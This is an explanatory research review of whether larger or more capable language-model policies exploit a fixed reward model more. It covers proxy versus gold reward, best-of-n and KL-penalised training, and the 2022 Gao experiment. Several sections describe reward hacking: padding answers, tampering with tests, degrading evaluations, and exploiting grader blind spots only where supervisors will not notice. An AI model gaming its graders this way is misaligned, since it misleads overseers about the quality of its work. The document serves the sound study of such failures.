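# Effect of policy model size and capability on reward model exploitation

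## The question and how exploitation is measured

Reward model exploitation occurs when a language model earns a higher score from an automatic grader without doing better work. The grader is usually a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the model that writes the answers, called the *policy*, or select among its answers, to raise that number. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, its number is called a *proxy reward*, and some ways of raising it depend on the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, the policy can raise its score by padding. To detect exploitation, researchers use a second score, the *gold reward*, which they keep out of training and treat as the truth. Exploitation is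 a gain in proxy reward that comes from the reward model's errors and is not matched by a gain in gold reward. When proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, researchers call it *overoptimization*.

The question is whether replacing a small policy with a larger or more capable one, while keeping the reward model fixed, leads to earlier or more severe exploitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), takes as given that exploitation "gets worse as models get smarter" and seeks to explain why. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the experiment on which most later work builds, found only a weak dependence on policy size. Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "smarter" and "worse".

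### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. The model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, so the loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, which will matter when subtracting one reward from another.

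With the reward model trained and fixed, there are two common ways to optimize against it. In *best-of-n* sampling the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest scorer. The policy's parameters never change. In reinforcement learning they do: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty, so that the policy in fact maximized

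r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting one, and β the price of moving away from it. Best-of-n can only return something that the starting policy already writes now and then. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and can make common an answer that the starting policy would almost never have produced.

### Why proxy and gold reward part

Gao and colleagues print a small example. They put the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" to a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and let a reward model of 12 million parameters choose among its answers. From ten samples it chose "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From a hundred it chose a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. More search had found an answer that the reward model liked better and that was plainly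 worse. (Single questions are noisy. At 30,000 samples the choice fell on a pothole, and gold reward was back up at 0.55.)

Proxy and gold reward diverge partly for a statistical reason. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting the answer with the highest proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If both are normally distributed, each unit of proxy reward gained brings on average Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) units of gold reward, or half a unit when the variances are equal. Gao and colleagues, who prove this, point out that such noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to optimization moving the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model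 may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A policy able to manipulate its grader on purpose would add a further cause. Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to do this, and warned that their trends might break down once models could.

### What "stronger" can mean

A "stronger" policy may have more parameters, be more skilled at the task, or have undergone more optimization, meaning more samples in best-of-n or more training steps. The question here is whether larger or more skilled policies exploit the reward model more when the amount of optimization is held equal. It is well documented that more optimization eventually brings more exploitation, but that doesn't answer this question. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives and tests a law in which the attainable gain in gold reward grows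 roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K, which the paper calls optimization pressure, is a budget for how far the policy may move. The law does not include the policy's parameter count.

Parameter count and skill also need separate measurements. Most experiments vary parameter count because researchers can measure it exactly, but the arguments are usually about skill. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reports that before any optimization, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters solved 33% of a held-out set of school mathematics problems and one with 1.5 billion solved 61%. Capability in the sense needed here also includes the ability to find ways to score well other than by doing the task, which benchmarks of ordinary task skill don't measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes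 between the behavior that a method could in principle represent and the behavior that a particular optimizer discovers. A large policy may therefore be able to write a clever exploit that training never finds.

### KL distance

Holding optimization equal requires a way to measure it. The usual one is the *KL distance* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. For a given prompt it is

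KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

with the average taken over answers y drawn from π. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. A policy that had become e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to write each of the answers it now writes would be at a distance of one nat.

For best-of-n there is a formula. Line up all the answers that the starting policy might write in order of proxy reward, and give each a rank u between 0 and 1, so that a single random answer has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. This equals log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and since E[log u] works out at −1/n,

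KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. The distance grows slowly after that. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used 12,500 samples per prompt to reach about 8.4 nats, and Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

The formula does not depend on the policy. If a small policy and a large one each write 16 answers and keep the best, the formula gives 1.84 nats for both, so comparing them at equal n also compares them at equal KL distance. This makes best-of-n convenient for studying policy size. However, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, close to exact only when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its n samples. Their counterexample is a policy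 with two equally likely answers, which can never move further than log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The bound is tight enough for long free-form answers, but for short answers, a policy that repeats itself more will have moved less than the formula implies.

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers must estimate the distance from samples. Two policies trained for the same number of steps may end up at different distances. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same change in reward. A policy can drift in directions that affect neither reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. KL distance is therefore a poor measure for comparing policies across optimization methods, though it is fair for comparing policies optimized with the same one.

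### Sooner and worse

Exploiting a reward model "more" can mean exploiting it earlier or to a greater extent. The studies use several measures of each.

| Kind | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Location of the gold peak | KL distance, training step or proxy reward at which gold reward is highest |
| Speed | Onset | First training step at which exploitation passes a set threshold |
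| Severity | Proxy–gold gap | Proxy reward minus gold reward on a common scale, or the growth of that difference since the start |
| Severity | Unmatched share | 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward) |
| Severity | Fall from peak | Highest gold reward minus gold reward at the end |
| Severity | Plateau | Level at which exploitation settles late in training |
| Severity | Final gold reward | Quality of the policy that comes out |

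The gap between proxy and gold reward is meaningful only when both are on the same scale. Wahi recommends reporting how the gap changes from the starting policy, along with the two rewards separately. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, then rescaled them. In some studies, the two measures can't be subtracted at all. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, rate policies by Elo, the system that ranks chess players from their results. They compute separate ratings for the proxy and the gold evaluator, so the difference between the two ratings has no meaning.

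Measuring exploitation by the fall in gold reward from its peak misses cases where gold reward stops rising but doesn't fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of one to two billion parameters by reinforcement learning and found that 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward had levelled off at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, so the fall from the peak showed almost no exploitation. The measured onset of exploitation depends on where the researcher sets the threshold, and in Wang's experiments changing the threshold changed the conclusion about policy size. The choice between peak and final reward can also reverse a ranking. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained against a purpose-trained judge (a language model that serves as the grader) peaked at 803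 gold Elo and ended at 501, while one trained against an off-the-shelf judge had a lower peak but ended at 542. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, object that mean rewards hide disagreement among the highest-scoring answers, where optimization has most of its effect, and they compare whole distributions of reward instead.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose we optimize a smaller and a larger policy against the same reward model, with rewards on a common scale, until both reach the same KL distance. For both, gold reward peaks halfway to that distance.

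| | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and gold reward at the start | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Gold reward at its peak | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Gold reward at the end | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Proxy reward at the end | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Gain in gold reward | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Proxy–gold gap at the end | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fall from peak | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unmatched share of proxy gain | 67% | 83% |

Size makes no difference to the gap or the fall from the peak. The larger policy exploits more when measured by the unmatched share, but only because it started with a higher gold reward and had less real improvement left to make. It is the better policy when measured by final gold reward. A researcher who reset both starting scores to zero would hide its head start and report that it finished behind, at 0.2 against 0.5. All of these numbers are correct, but the growth of the gap at equal KL distance comes closest to measuring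 the effect of size on exploitation. Final gold reward mixes exploitation with the policy's initial skill, though a developer choosing which policy to release may reasonably care more about final gold reward.

### A model in place of people

Ideally the gold reward would be human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare reference summaries with summaries from policies optimized to varying degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization people liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. Few researchers have repeated this experiment, because it requires many human judgments at many points in training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people cannot provide numerical scores quickly enough during training, which is why nearly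 all earlier work used a synthetic setting.

Gao and colleagues introduced that setting, using a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against a proxy, using the gold model only to measure how well the policies were really doing. The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxies because, as Coste and colleagues explain, it has to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a proxy to capture in full. Coste and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels in some of their runs to reflect disagreement between people.

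The synthetic setting makes exploitation easy to measure, but it captures only exploitation of differences between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues note the main omission, which is exploitation of the human labels that the setting replaces. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and a policy could learn to produce such answers. The setting also misses errors that the proxy and the gold model share, since a policy that exploits them raises both scores and seems to improve. If more capable policies are better at finding these errors, the setting will understate the effect of capability by an amount that cannot be measured within it. Wang, Du and colleagues reduced the risk by averaging two gold models and checking them against judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs. The gold model may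 also be less reliable on outputs from heavily optimized policies. The one Raychev and colleagues used agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but this does not show how well it would match readers on stories written by such a policy.

Policy sizes are also hard to compare because the gold model has to remain stronger than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a proxy of the same size as each policy. Its summarization experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model for policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial OpenAI model, for policies of 2.8 and 3 billion. Comparing the small and large policies would therefore mix the effect of policy size with the effects of changing the proxy and the gold model.

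## Theoretical reasons to expect more, equal or less exploitation

Theory alone does not settle whether a larger policy should exploit a fixed reward model more. Arguments from search and manipulation predict more exploitation. If reinforcement learning only reweights outputs the starting policy already produces, size should have no effect of its own. Selection on noise suggests that a larger policy may gain less real quality from the same optimization. A policy that can do the task without an exploit also has less to gain from one. These arguments can all be sound at once because each assumes something different about what changes as the policy grows.

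### Search over more behaviors

A larger network can usually reproduce a smaller one of the same design, for instance by setting its extra weights to zero. The larger policy can then do everything the smaller one can, so the highest proxy reward it can reach is at least as high. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) adopts this view when it defines an agent's optimization power as its effective search space of policies, which grows with model size, training time and how precisely the agent can observe and act.

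The argument doesn't determine whether gold reward rises or falls. Suppose only three behaviors exist. Behavior A has a gold reward of 5 and a proxy reward of 5, B has 6 and 7, and C has 1 and 9. The smallest policy can produce only A, a larger one A and B, and the largest all three. Each policy settles on the behavior with the highest proxy reward it can produce, so gold reward rises from 5 to 6 and then falls to 1 as policy size increases.

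| Behaviors available | Behavior chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A, B | B | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| A, B, C | C | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Proxy reward necessarily rises with each increase in policy size, while gold reward goes from 5 to 6 and then down to 1. A researcher who compared only the two smaller policies would conclude that larger policies earn more gold reward. If C had a gold reward of 9, the largest policy would be the best of the three, with no gap between its proxy and gold reward. The effect of size therefore depends on how wrong the reward model is about the behaviors that the larger policy adds.

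*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines hackability relative to a set of policies. A proxy is *hackable* if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, but the proxy gives one point for a clean attic and none for the other rooms. If the robot can clean at most one room, no switch raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If it becomes capable of cleaning two, the same proxy becomes hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains a point of proxy reward and loses a point of true reward. Adding policies can't make a hackable proxy unhackable, since the larger set still contains every harmful pair in the smaller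 one.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, which either rank all policies equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. For finite sets of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this second theorem but keeps its main conclusion.) Neither theorem distinguishes small language models from large ones. The impossibility result does not apply to language models of any size, because it requires a set that includes every slight variation on some policy, and no language model has enough parameters to vary the probability of every possible text independently. The definition of hackability also requires only that a harmful step exists. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that optimization takes, so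 training may never hack a hackable proxy.

The idea of nested sets is weaker for language models because they give every possible text some probability, however small. For a single prompt, the small policy can therefore already write anything the large one can. A larger network adds the ability to produce suitable answers reliably across many prompts. In best-of-n sampling, this ability does not widen the search, because the parameters stay fixed and both policies draw the same number of samples. The search argument therefore applies mainly to reinforcement learning, and to exploits that take skill to carry out.

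A theorem in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) relates reward hacking to the policy's parameter count, P. Zhang and colleagues train a language model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language, and reward it when an automatic solver can solve the result. The policy can exploit this reward by dropping constraints, which makes the problem easier. A small change to the policy's parameters alters this proxy reward by approximately the dot product of the change and the reward's gradient. Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the gradient of correctness from the proxy reward's gradient and treat the remainder as the reward-hacking gradient. Among changes of a fixed length, the one that increases reward hacking most points along this reward-hacking gradient, and its effect is proportional to the gradient's length. If the gradient's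 P components are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, that length is about σ√P. A policy with four times as many parameters could therefore gain twice as much unearned reward from a step of the same length.

This assumption is strong because it requires every parameter to matter equally and independently at every network size. If the same were true of the gradient of correctness, it would also grow as √P, and a larger policy could improve its real performance proportionally faster. The share of its proxy reward gains not matched by real improvement might then stay the same. The theorem also describes the worst possible step, whereas training follows the gradient of the whole proxy reward, including the part that reflects real quality. Zhang and colleagues use the result to compare network designs, and their main experiments do not test the predicted growth because they use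 only one model size, 7 billion parameters.

### Manipulating the grader

In the search argument, optimization finds the reward model's errors by chance, but a sufficiently capable policy might exploit them deliberately. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates this deliberate kind, adversarial Goodhart, from three other ways a measure fails once someone optimizes it. Regressional Goodhart corresponds to selection on noise, and extremal Goodhart to the drift towards answers unlike the reward model's training data, both described above. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose own goals lead it to undermine the measure.

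Reinforcement learning resembles the cobra effect, named after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and found people breeding them. Someone attaches an incentive to a measure, and the agent then finds and changes a variable that affects the measure but was constant or unobserved when the measure was chosen. For a reward model, the variable might be whether a response claims that an expert has checked the answer. If such claims were almost absent from the comparison data, the reward model could fit that data without learning to tell when they are false.

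*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) connects manipulation to capability through *situational awareness*, the ability to identify and use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances. For a policy in training, this includes knowledge of how supervisors will respond to its behavior and which data and algorithms they are probably using. Such a policy could exploit the blind spots of people or of a learned reward model, and do so only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalizing the exploits that supervisors catch would then teach it to prefer those they miss. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a similar escalation, in which more capable policies move from exploiting surface features such as length and politeness to exploiting the weaknesses of the particular evaluator, and then the tests, logs and tools on which the evaluation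 depends.

If this is right, exploitation could change abruptly with capability. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) shows how, using a model from the economics of employment. An agent divides a budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluator measures. Because the agent responds partly to the score and partly to the designer's real aims, it puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects. Suppose there are two equally valuable aspects, quality in each is the square root of the effort put into it, and the agent gives the unmeasured one half its proper weight. The agent will put 80% of its effort into the measured aspect, and total quality will be about 95% of what the same effort could have achieved. That percentage does not depend on the budget, so a more capable agent, meaning one with a larger budget, does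 better work but loses the same share of quality to distortion.

Wang and Huang then allow the agent to spend effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate. While its effort budget is small, the agent gains more from working on the task. As the budget grows, further work on the task brings smaller gains, and past some threshold degrading the evaluation becomes worthwhile. Beyond that threshold, more capability could make the outcome worse for the designer. Wang and Huang conjecture both the threshold and the decline. A complete proof would require showing that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with the budget, which they have not done in general. They also assume that a fixed evaluation covers less as outputs become more complex.

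With a threshold of this kind, exploitation could stay flat as small policies grow and then rise steeply in larger ones, so experiments with weak policies would be uninformative about strong ones. Gao and colleagues warned that their trends might fail once policies could manipulate a reward model, and that this manipulation might come with a sudden change in behavior.

The ability to predict a grader's mistakes does not by itself lead a policy to exploit them. Such a policy can probably also predict what the user wanted, so something has to favor exploiting the mistakes over doing what the user wanted. Reinforcement learning does this by making whatever scored well more likely, whether or not the policy has anything like an intention to deceive. Best-of-n favors exploitation less strongly because it can only select manipulative answers that the policy already writes. The grader's ability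 also matters, and researchers disagree about whether exploitation depends on the policy's capability or on how far that capability exceeds the grader's.

### The starting policy as a prior

The case for no effect of size begins with the penalized objective that Stiennon and colleagues used, in which the policy maximizes reward minus β times its KL distance from the starting policy. Fix a prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of answer y. The quantity to maximize is

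Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

with the sums taken over all answers and the probabilities π(y) adding up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

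Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a constant Z, gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting policy π₀ is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence, and the optimized policy is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. Parameter count does not appear in the formula, so if training reaches this optimum, policy size can affect the outcome only through π₀. Gao and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for their finding that policy size made little difference. They hypothesized that a larger policy differs only in starting with a more accurate model of how people write answers.

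Policies of different sizes start with different priors, so they need not exploit a reward model equally. Theory does predict equal exploitation in one special case, where the larger policy's answers have the same joint distribution of proxy and gold reward as the smaller policy's, except that both rewards are higher by a constant c. With a KL penalty of strength β, the constant multiplies every answer's weight by exp(c/β), which cancels when the weights are normalized. Both policies then move the same KL distance and make the same gains in proxy and gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards is the same for both policies. Best-of-n gives the same result, because adding a constant doesn't change which answer ranks highest.

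The more often the prior produces exploits, the more often the optimized policy does. Suppose an exploit scores 3, every other answer scores 1, and β is 0.5. Optimization multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(2/0.5), or about 55. A policy that used the exploit in 0.1% of its answers then uses it in 5%, and one that started at 1% rises to 36%. If larger policies understand their graders better and therefore write more exploits from the start, the manipulation argument works through the prior, and the Bayesian formula predicts more exploitation.

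A greater difficulty is that researchers often train without the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy then writes only the highest-scoring answer, or only the tied answers if several share the top score. If there is no tie, the starting policy doesn't influence this optimum and can affect the result only if training stops well short of the optimum. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments, and justified the Bayesian reading by their finding that a penalty affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that early stopping is an implicit form of KL regularization but doubts that Korbak and colleagues' formal result extends to it.

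In an idealized form of training it does extend. Suppose that the log-probability of each answer grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward. After time t the policy is

π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t·r(y)) / Z_t,

which is the penalized optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping earlier is then exactly equivalent to a heavier penalty. Biologists use the same growth rule to describe competing types in a population, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related tool from biology, the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with reproductive success. The paper reports a simulation with a small policy whose possible outputs could all be listed. The reward function stayed the same throughout, while the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with answer quality varied. Traits correlated with reward spread,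 negatively correlated ones declined, and the equation tracked both closely. A real language model departs from this ideal because its answers share parameters and because training sees only a limited number of samples. An exploit that never turns up among those samples can't earn a reward, whatever it would have scored.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model of 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy with much smaller KL shifts than supervised training on fixed answers. For a simplified setting, they also prove that policy-gradient training, the family to which PPO belongs, converges to the policy closest to the starting one among all those that solve the task. With a pass-or-fail reward, this closest policy is the starting policy restricted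 to answers that pass, with their relative frequencies unchanged, so the prior still shapes the policy even after complete optimization. But the result only selects among policies that tie for the highest reward. Learned reward models give continuous scores, so exact ties are rare, and training without a penalty still moves towards a single highest-scoring answer. The finding therefore supports the Bayesian argument better for pass-or-fail graders than for the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

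A policy's size can also affect how closely training approaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to approximate the target well, and they note that a given network may be unable to represent the ideal posterior. A larger network may approximate it better. When the target rewards mistakes, a better approximation reproduces them more faithfully, which is again a reason to expect more exploitation from larger policies.

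### Selection on noise

Even if size acts only through the starting policy, that policy affects how much of a gain in proxy reward is real. When proxy reward is gold reward X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed, the real share of any gain is Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where Var(X) measures how much quality varies among one policy's answers to a prompt. Gao and colleagues show that this also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded rather than normal. If a larger policy's answers are more uniform in quality, but the reward model's errors vary as much on them as on a smaller policy's answers, a smaller share of any gain is real.

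With best-of-16 sampling, the expected gain in proxy reward is about 1.77 × √(Var(X) + Var(Z)), because the highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. As an example, consider two policies that both have an error variance of 1, but whose variance in quality is 1 for one and 0.25 for the other.

| | Quality variance 1 | Quality variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 2.50 | 1.97 |
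| Real share of the gain | 50% | 20% |
| Gain in gold reward | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Growth of the proxy–gold gap | 1.25 | 1.58 |

Both policies have moved about 1.84 nats. The policy with more uniform answers gains less than a third as much gold reward, while its gap grows by only about a quarter more. The gap can grow by at most 1.77, which would happen if all of a policy's answers were equally good and selection acted on error alone. Under this argument, a larger policy should gain much less gold reward from optimization, but its gap should be only moderately larger.

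The assumption that a larger policy's answers vary less in quality is plausible for easy tasks, on which a capable policy does well almost every time, but it can fail on harder ones. Let quality be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and is largest when p is one half. If all the problems in Wang's mathematics experiments were equally hard, the starting success rates of 33% and 61% would give a variance of 0.22 for the smaller policy and 0.24 for the larger. The variance of the error may also change with policy size. If the standard deviations of quality and error both halved because a larger policy's answers were more alike, the real share would stay the same, but the gain in gold reward and the growth of the gap would both halve.

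The shape of the error distribution matters as much as its variance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines whether heavy optimization is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same question for training with a KL penalty. They call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If this probability is 1/t², for example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A policy that produced them once in a thousand answers would raise its average proxy reward by more than one unit, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.006 nats. Still larger errors would give the same gain with a smaller divergence. A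 KL penalty therefore doesn't prevent a policy from reaching any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, gold reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. To test whether the tails are light in practice, they sampled 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores were approximately normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring texts found only modest rewards, on texts that the chat model would almost never write. This suggests light tails, though Kwa and colleagues think the independence their theorem requires probably doesn't hold in practice. The tails also depend on which policy writes the answers, and these tests did not compare policies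 of different capability. A larger policy that occasionally wrote text with an extremely high score would exploit the reward model far more than the calculation with normal errors implies.

### Honest success

A policy gains less from an exploit if it already scores well by doing the task. In the Bayesian example above, the exploit scored 3 while all other answers scored 1, and it grew from 1% of answers to 36%. If a more skilled policy's other answers scored 2, the same exploit under the same penalty would grow from 1% to only 7%, even though the reward model's error on the exploit is the same.

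Under pass-or-fail grading, honest solutions and successful exploits earn the same reward. If training ends at the fully rewarded policy closest to the initial one, as in the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, the final share of exploits equals their initial share among passing answers. A weak policy that starts with 5% honest solutions and 1% successful exploits would therefore end with one exploit in every six answers. A stronger policy that starts with 30% honest solutions and the same 1% of exploits would end with one in 31. Honest success also slows the spread of an exploit, because the rate of spread depends on how far the exploit's reward exceeds the policy's average reward.

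Pan and colleagues found that larger agents flew better in the video game Riverraid, which raised both the proxy reward, given for surviving while shooting little, and the true game score. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stronger models showed a smaller gap between performance on visible and hidden tests because their software more often worked as intended.

The argument is most convincing when the reward has a maximum that honest work can reach. Once a program passes every test, tampering with the tests can't raise its reward. A learned reward model usually has no such maximum. In the example with three behaviors, C scored 9 and B, the best real work, scored 7, so a policy that always produced B would still have gained by switching to C.

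The comparison between weak and strong policies also held the task and the frequency of exploits constant, but both may vary in practice. Developers may give stronger policies harder problems, which they solve honestly no more often than a weaker policy solved easier ones. Greater capability may also make exploits more common in the starting policy. If the stronger policy began with exploits in 6% of its answers instead of 1%, and still solved 30% honestly, it would end up exploiting the grader in one answer out of six, the same as the weaker policy. Under this pass-or-fail grading, a more capable policy exploits less only if its capability has increased honest solutions by a larger factor than successful exploits.

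## The 2022 experiment that found little effect of policy size

Later work on policy size usually cites an experiment that Gao and colleagues reported in a short subsection of a longer paper. They optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against small proxy reward models and tracked both proxy and gold reward. They thought the larger policy might overoptimize much faster, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

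### Two policies and a small proxy

Gao and colleagues used two policies from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and first trained each for two passes over human-written answers. The prompts were instructions for many kinds of language task. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The InstructGPT researchers had used the same reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, to make the policies easier to compare.

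In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues optimized each policy against a 12-million-parameter proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, PPO with no KL penalty. They then repeated the PPO runs with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. They mostly used PPO's default settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues summarize each experiment with a curve for the gain in gold reward, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance. They use the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. The curves are

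R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first and β how soon it turns down.

The best-of-n curve has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement-learning form after seeing all the data, and it can't be right near the start of training because its slope there is infinite.

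The best-of-n curve, αd − βd², has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The caption to one of the paper's plots gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Both locations depend only on the ratio of α to β. If two policies peak at the same distance d*, they have the same ratio, and their best-of-n curves are both R(d) = βd(2d* − d), with only β differing. One curve is a vertically stretched copy of the other, so a policy that gains 30% less gold reward by the peak also loses 30% less at any given distance past it. The same is true of the reinforcement-learning curve. If small and large policies peaked at the same distance, a developer could find a safe stopping distance with a small policy, which takes less compute, and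 reuse it for a large one.

The size of the proxy reward model, by contrast, did move the peak. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew while β fell, so gold reward kept rising to a greater distance. Gao and colleagues had thought that a larger policy might also move the peak, but to a smaller distance.

### What the larger policy did differently

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak, most clearly in the best-of-n results. Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has exploited the proxy by the gap between proxy and gold reward. This gap barely changed with policy size, so they conclude that larger policies "don't overoptimize more".

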